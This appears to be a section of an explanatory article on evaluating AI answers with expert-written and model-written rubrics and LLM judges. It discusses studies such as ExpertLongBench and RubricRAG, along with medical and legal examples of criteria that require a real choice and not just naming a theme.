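Their reasons help explain the gap. Experts rejected answers that could do harm, such as one that told a person with a few vague symptoms what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often missed such problems and listed how closely an answer followed the request as a strength. It also tended to rate longer answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient.

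GPT-4 is now an old model, and in the newer study of financial models, the judge agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with one another. Better judge models may explain part of the difference, and the difference in tasks may explain some of it too. GPT-4 had to decide which whole answer was better, while the judge in the newer study checked one expert-written criterion at a time. An expert who writes a good rubric has already done much of the work that requires expertise.

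Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored. But both had marked replies wrong for only asking for clarification, although the scoring rules put these in a separate category. The researchers corrected 238 labels on vague questions. Without that correction, the error rate on those questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 52%.

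### What model-written rubrics miss

Writing a rubric takes so much expert time that researchers have tried having models do it. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 11 long professional tasks, and the rubric for just one of them took more than ten hours of experts' time. The researchers then had GPT-4o write checklists for three of the tasks and examined the results by hand.

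| Task | Experts' items | GPT-4o's items | Subjective | Unsuitable or redundant | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal case | 26 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Write a clinical note | 29 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Describe a molecule | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

One item on the legal checklist was whether another expert had reviewed the summary, which no one could tell from reading it. A clinical item on "assessment accuracy" combined the reading of symptoms, the diagnosis and the use of guidelines, so a low score wouldn't show which of the three had gone wrong. The chemistry checklist left out the molecule's conjugate acid and base, which the experts had included. Like a default answer, these checklists contain sensible general points but miss some details that matter to a specialist.

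The test is limited because GPT-4o saw only a description of each task, and the researchers judged its checklists against the benchmark's own. Still, *RubricBench* (2026) found a similar gap with several methods for generating rubrics. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human-written criteria, and it started from general criteria chosen by people.

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tried to narrow the gap by showing a model the physicians' rubrics for similar questions. For each HealthBench question, a program found the 20 most similar questions in a separate set, and Qwen3-14B used their rubrics as examples to write a new one. A judge model then scored the same answers with both the generated rubrics and the physicians' own. The table shows how closely the rankings from the two sets of scores matched, where 1 means they were identical.

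| Examples shown to the model | Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| None | 0.426 |
| Rubrics for random questions | 0.466 |
| Rubrics for similar questions | 0.495 |
| Rubrics for similar questions, without step-by-step reasoning | 0.545 |

Retrieved examples narrowed the gap, but it remained large. Random examples accounted for a third of the gain and turning off the model's reasoning accounted for more than another third, so most of the gain had little to do with finding similar questions. On a looser measure, the share of physicians' criteria with no close match among the generated criteria fell from 56% to 41%, but the generated criteria became more repetitive.

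In one case from the paper, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote mostly general criteria, such as giving clear steps for contacting emergency services. With examples, it added practical ones, such as having a plan for transport and checking the condition of mother and baby while waiting. Neither set of criteria included the physicians' instruction to raise the hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby.

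The first version also mistakenly attached negative points to good behaviour, such as avoiding advice to manage complications at home, so a safe answer would lose points. Five of its ten criteria had this fault, compared with one of the 12 written with examples. Some of the benefit of examples may therefore come from showing the model how the points work.

The physicians' rubric isn't a perfect standard either. One criterion gives 7 points for advising light pressure to help a slow labour progress, and another deducts 10 points for much the same advice. A generated rubric could correlate less with the physicians' rubric because it is more consistent.

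*Rubricon* (2026) continues this line of work by scoring the same answers with generated and expert rubrics on several benchmarks, including HealthBench.

### When the rubric is part of the prompt

An expert rubric can also help separate vagueness from difficulty. Ruan and colleagues made the prompt for the hardest of their 11 tasks complete by adding the full rubric to it. The task was to use court transcripts to write a statement of facts for a legal appeal.

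With the rubric added to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 6.2 to 32.5 out of 100, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.9 to 28.6. Much of the original failure was therefore due to what the prompt left out. But a competent lawyer would know what such a statement should contain, so the rubric supplied expertise as well as instructions. Missing instructions also can't explain why the scores were still low with the rubric included. The average task was longer than GPT-4o could process, so the researchers cut off the excess, which may explain part of its low score. Gemini did no better, though, even though it could process far more text.

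### Criteria that a list of themes can't meet

A rubric can reward an answer for naming a theme without using it. *RubricBench* describes a case in which an answer passed a model-written checklist because it had the expected technical parts. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that the task wasn't feasible, and people rejected it for "misleading completeness".

Ruan and colleagues measured both whether answers covered the items on experts' checklists and whether they got those items right. Models produced something for over 67% of the items, but the best model's overall score was only 26.8 out of 100. To calculate that score, one model extracted the relevant part of an answer for each item, and a second compared it with what an expert had written. An answer that named the wrong legal remedy would cover the item but get no credit. In reports on companies' environmental and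 social records, answers that covered more items tended to score lower.

The knee question shows how to write criteria that require a choice:

| Rewards naming the theme | Requires using it |
|---|---|
| Mentions anti-inflammatory gels | Recommends a gel as the first treatment to try |
| Mentions that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys | Advises this patient against ibuprofen tablets because of the two drugs in the blood pressure tablet |
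| Mentions paracetamol | Doesn't recommend taking paracetamol regularly |

One answer might describe all three treatments, list the general risks of each and suggest talking to a doctor. It would meet all three criteria on the left but only the last one on the right. Another might recommend the gel, explain why this patient should avoid ibuprofen tablets and stop there. It would meet two criteria on the left and all three on the right, so it would score lower than the first answer under the left rubric and higher under the right one.

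Stricter criteria require the expert to commit to an answer, and a rubric that allows only one choice will penalise other defensible ones. The criterion about tablets also combines a recommendation with a reason, so it may be unclear how a judge model should score an answer that has only one of them. Splitting it in two would allow partial credit, but the reason should earn points only alongside the right recommendation. Otherwise an answer could again earn points for explaining the danger even if its recommendation ignored that danger.

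The rubric also has to change with the case and the prompt. If the patient takes no other medicines and the gel has already failed, an answer that recommends ibuprofen tablets should be accepted. For the vague knee question, the rubric should give credit for asking for context, as HealthBench does, or for making the advice depend on the missing details.
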